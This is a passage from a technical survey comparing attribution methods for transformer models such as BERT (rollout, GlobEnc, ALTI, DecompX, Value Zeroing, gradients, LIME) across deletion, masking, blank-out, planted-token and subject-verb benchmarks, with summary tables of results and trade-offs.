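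Rollout's correlation with blank-out scores also depends on the model. It was 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small encoder, which also had to distinguish singular from plural, but is about zero or slightly negative in BERT.

Modarressi and colleagues disputed the result for Value Zeroing. Its combined scores performed poorly when they applied them to RoBERTa on SST-2 and MNLI and masked whole groups of words. They acknowledged that the different models and tasks may partly explain the disagreement, but mainly blamed the blank-out test, which removes one word at a time and so misses words that can replace each other. This objection is weaker for the BLiMP sentences, which have only one cue each. The poor result on longer texts may also come from multiplying Value Zeroing's layer scores, which don't add up like shares.

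### Why GlobEnc matches gradients but not deletion

GlobEnc had a correlation of 0.77 with gradients on SST-2, yet it did much worse than ALTI in the deletion test on the same dataset. These results are compatible because the gradient score does about as well as GlobEnc in deletion tests. On SST-2, the length of gradient times input had a comprehensiveness of 0.199, close to GlobEnc's 0.174. In Modarressi and colleagues' later masking tests, the average fall in probability was 0.310 for gradient times input and 0.307 for GlobEnc. GlobEnc seems to closely approximate a gradient score that isn't the best guide to which words matter.

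The near-zero correlation with blank-out scores is harder to explain. The task alone can't be the reason, because GlobEnc's comprehensiveness on verb number was more than twice rollout's. But the deletion test used natural sentences from Wikipedia and depended only on the highest-scoring words, whereas the blank-out test used short artificial sentences and compared the rankings of all tokens.

The sign of a score may also matter. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do", but the singular "Martha" could mislead the model towards "does". If blanking out "Martha" raises the probability of "do", its blank-out score is negative and it ranks last. A measure based on length would rank "Martha" near the top if it added a long vector at [MASK]. The gradient reference used to test GlobEnc was also a length, so it didn't penalize such a ranking. However,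 ALTI and Value Zeroing did better without giving negative scores, so signs can't be the whole explanation.

### Hidden states and class scores

The deletion and blank-out tests measure changes in a prediction, but GlobEnc and ALTI score tokens' contributions to a hidden state. Even a method that scores these contributions perfectly can do badly on the tests if the classifier does not use part of that state.

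DecompX avoids this mismatch by including the classifier. The table gives the average falls in probability from the masking tests by Modarressi and colleagues, with the methods separated by what they explain:

| | Explains | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | Class score | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients | Class score | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
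| Gradient times input | Class score | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| ALTI | Hidden state | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| DecompX without the classifier | Hidden state | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc | Hidden state | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |

DecompX explains the class score far better than the other measures. Among the measures of the hidden state, ALTI does best on SST-2 and HateXplain. On MNLI and QNLI, where the model compares two texts, DecompX without the classifier does best, and integrated gradients also beat ALTI. ALTI did best on every test in its own paper, but those tests covered only sentiment and verb number, and its lead doesn't extend to every task.

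DecompX has a further advantage in this test because its scores can be positive or negative. Suppose a review reads "great cast, dull plot" and the model judges it positive. DecompX can give "dull" a negative score, so the test masks "great" and leaves "dull", which pushes the prediction towards negative. A measure without signs may rank both words highly, and masking both leaves a neutral text. With DecompX, the model's average accuracy on SST-2 fell to 40.8%, below the 50% expected by chance, as one would expect if the remaining words often favoured the wrong class. The gradient methods in the table also explain the class score, but Modarressi and colleagues reduced each gradient vector to its length, which removes the sign. Part of DecompX's lead over these methods may come from that choice.

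In another test, they trained a new BERT model on only the highest-scoring 20% of the tokens in each review. It classified 92.2% of the SST-2 reviews correctly using the tokens selected by DecompX, 88.3% with ALTI, 72.4% with GlobEnc and 64.6% with integrated gradients. The original model was 92.9% accurate on full reviews. The test may overrate DecompX, which selects words that support the original model's prediction. Those words can reveal the prediction even if they didn't decide it. For example, showing only the positive words in a mixed review makes it obvious that the prediction was positive.

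The choice of test also tends to favour new methods, since the researchers who introduce a method usually choose the test too. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared its new method with rollout and others in masking tests on BERT-base and four other models, and again reported the best results for the new method.

### What should replace a deleted word?

As with blank-out scores, deletion may change a prediction only because the altered text is strange. Modarressi and colleagues used [MASK] instead of deletion because [MASK] appeared often in BERT's original training, but it doesn't appear when a classifier is later trained on reviews. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, suspected that this makes [MASK] a poor replacement. They tested LIME, a method that replaces or deletes random words in many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.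 LIME found the decisive words more reliably with [UNK] than with [MASK] in almost all settings, and deletion was worse on average than either.

The choice of what replaces removed inputs can reverse a ranking. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested explanations for models that recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the class probability, where lower is better. When they set removed pixels to zero, a Vision Transformer explained by rollout scored 0.211, while three other models explained by Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order of the models reversed.

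This comparison doesn't show that rollout is better than Grad-CAM, because both the models and the explanation methods differ. RISE, which needs only the model's outputs for randomly masked images, scored about 0.1 on all four models, beating rollout on the Vision Transformer. Jia and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the explanation method and how pixels are removed.

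Another approach is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In an existing sufficiency test of this kind, a token with a score of 0.9 keeps its input vector 90% of the time, and otherwise a zero vector replaces it. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that this favours measures with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all measures keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens:

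$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one measure gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them the squares, 0.81, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16. The rankings are identical, but the first measure keeps 60% of the tokens on average and the second about 40%. If $\pi$ is 60%, the correction leaves the first set of scores unchanged and takes the square root of the second, which makes the two sets equal.

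Huang and Chan also ran their tests in two ways, either letting the model compute new attention weights for the altered text or keeping the weights from the original text. With the original weights, the result mainly reflects the content that each token supplies. This seems fairer to DecompX and Value Zeroing, which both treat the attention weights as fixed. Their comparison included Value Zeroing, but used the decoder models Llama and Mistral. None of the deletion tests on BERT described above held the attention weights fixed.

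### Planted answers

Computing gradients doesn't require giving the model unusual inputs, but different gradient scores can conflict. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT sentiment classifier gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence by gradient length, the lowest by gradient times input, and a middling score by integrated gradients. A high correlation with "gradients" therefore means little unless one knows which version the researchers used and how well it works.

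Bastings and colleagues tested which scores work by using data in which they knew which tokens determined the label. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labeled each copy according to the inserted tokens. In the simplest version, one token means "negative" and another means "positive". In the second version, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present, and in the last version the order of two tokens determines the label. They added the altered copies to the original texts, which made the training set 20% larger.

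They then checked that the model used the planted tokens. BERT models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of new altered texts correctly, while models trained only on the original data classified 50% correctly. Since the labels of the altered texts depended only on the planted tokens, a faithful score should rank those tokens highest. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the one or two highest-ranked tokens, depending on how many determine the label.

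Gradient length had a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 on BERT across three datasets and the three versions. LIME with 3,000 masked copies ranged from 0.59 to 1.00, and integrated gradients with [MASK] as the baseline ranged from 0.47 to 0.99. Gradient times input, computed as a dot product, ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. On an LSTM, an older type of network, the dot product found a single planted token every time, while gradient length often failed.

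On SST-2, gradient length found almost every planted token and integrated gradients missed many, but integrated gradients had slightly higher comprehensiveness in Ferrando and colleagues' deletion test. Part of this difference may come from how each study turned integrated gradients into one number per token, since Ferrando and colleagues used the length and Bastings and colleagues used the dot product.

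Planting tokens gives the most trustworthy answers of any test here, but only for an easy problem. Real reviews rarely depend on one or two tokens, and BERT never saw the planted ones during pretraining, so it may process them in an unusually simple way. Bastings and colleagues didn't test rollout, and GlobEnc, ALTI, DecompX and Value Zeroing came later. The same texts could be used to test all of these measures, because the final hidden state at [CLS] must contain information from the planted tokens if the classifier gets the label right.

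### The verb's subject as the right answer

Arras and colleagues used natural sentences in which a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and treated the verb's subject as the token that a measure should score highest. They collected about 29,000 samples, used a grammar parser to find the subjects, and included only the model's correct predictions. The table gives the share of cases in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit extends ALTI by dividing the predicted word's score among the input tokens.

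| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient (length) | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient length ties for first place on BERT but is barely better than chance on Llama, so a good result on one model may not carry over to another. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes so much. They didn't run ALTI-Logit on BERT because they would have had to redesign the method for BERT's order of normalization. Gradient length did far better than the dot product on BERT, as it did with the planted tokens.

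An earlier benchmark of this kind mistakenly treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when the verb belonged to another one. On GPT-2 small, this mistake lowered ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the subject's rank, from 0.81 to about 0.60. An error this large is a reason for caution about small differences between methods in other tests.

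Even a correct parse identifies only the word that people would expect a model to use. In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, "At least four players from the 1983 draft now [MASK] as coaches", the word "four" also shows that the verb must be plural. If BERT relied on "four", a faithful measure would rank that word above "players" and score lower as a result. The BLiMP sentences avoid this problem because each has only one cue. But if people judge a measure by whether the words it highlights look sensible, they may prefer one that hides a model's mistakes.

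### Which measure answers which question?

The costs below are for BERT-base, and "run" means one pass of a text through the model.

| Question | Measure | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one recover the input token from its hidden state? | Linear map and nearest input vector | Training one map per layer | Can't tell a preserved token from one that BERT predicted again from context |
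| How strongly does a hidden state react to each input token? | Hidden Token Attribution | 768 backward passes per hidden state | Covers only tiny changes and ignores the size of the input |
| Which attention weights have no effect on a head's output? | Effective attention | About twice the running time | Normally changes nothing in texts of up to 64 tokens |
| How much does one layer's attention step add from the context? | Context-mixing ratio | One run plus vector lengths | Counts older context in the residual connection as the position's own |
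| Which positions does one layer draw on? | Value Zeroing | One extra run of each layer per token | Gives no share to the residual connection and understates redundant tokens |
| How do attention weights combine across layers? | Attention rollout | One run plus matrix products | Ignores value vectors and assumes the strength of the residual connection |
| Which input tokens shaped the final hidden state? | ALTI, or DecompX without the classifier | One run plus vector calculations; DecompX needs far more memory | ALTI misses cancellation between layers; both treat attention weights as fixed |
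| Which tokens count for or against a class? | DecompX | Stores one vector per input token at every position | Depends on conventions for dividing nonlinear steps and biases |
| Does the prediction depend on one particular word? | Blank-out score | One extra run per token | Misses words that can replace each other and creates unusual texts |
| Did a BERT classifier learn to rely on one or two telltale tokens? | Gradient length | One run and one backward pass | Has no sign and can fail on other kinds of model |
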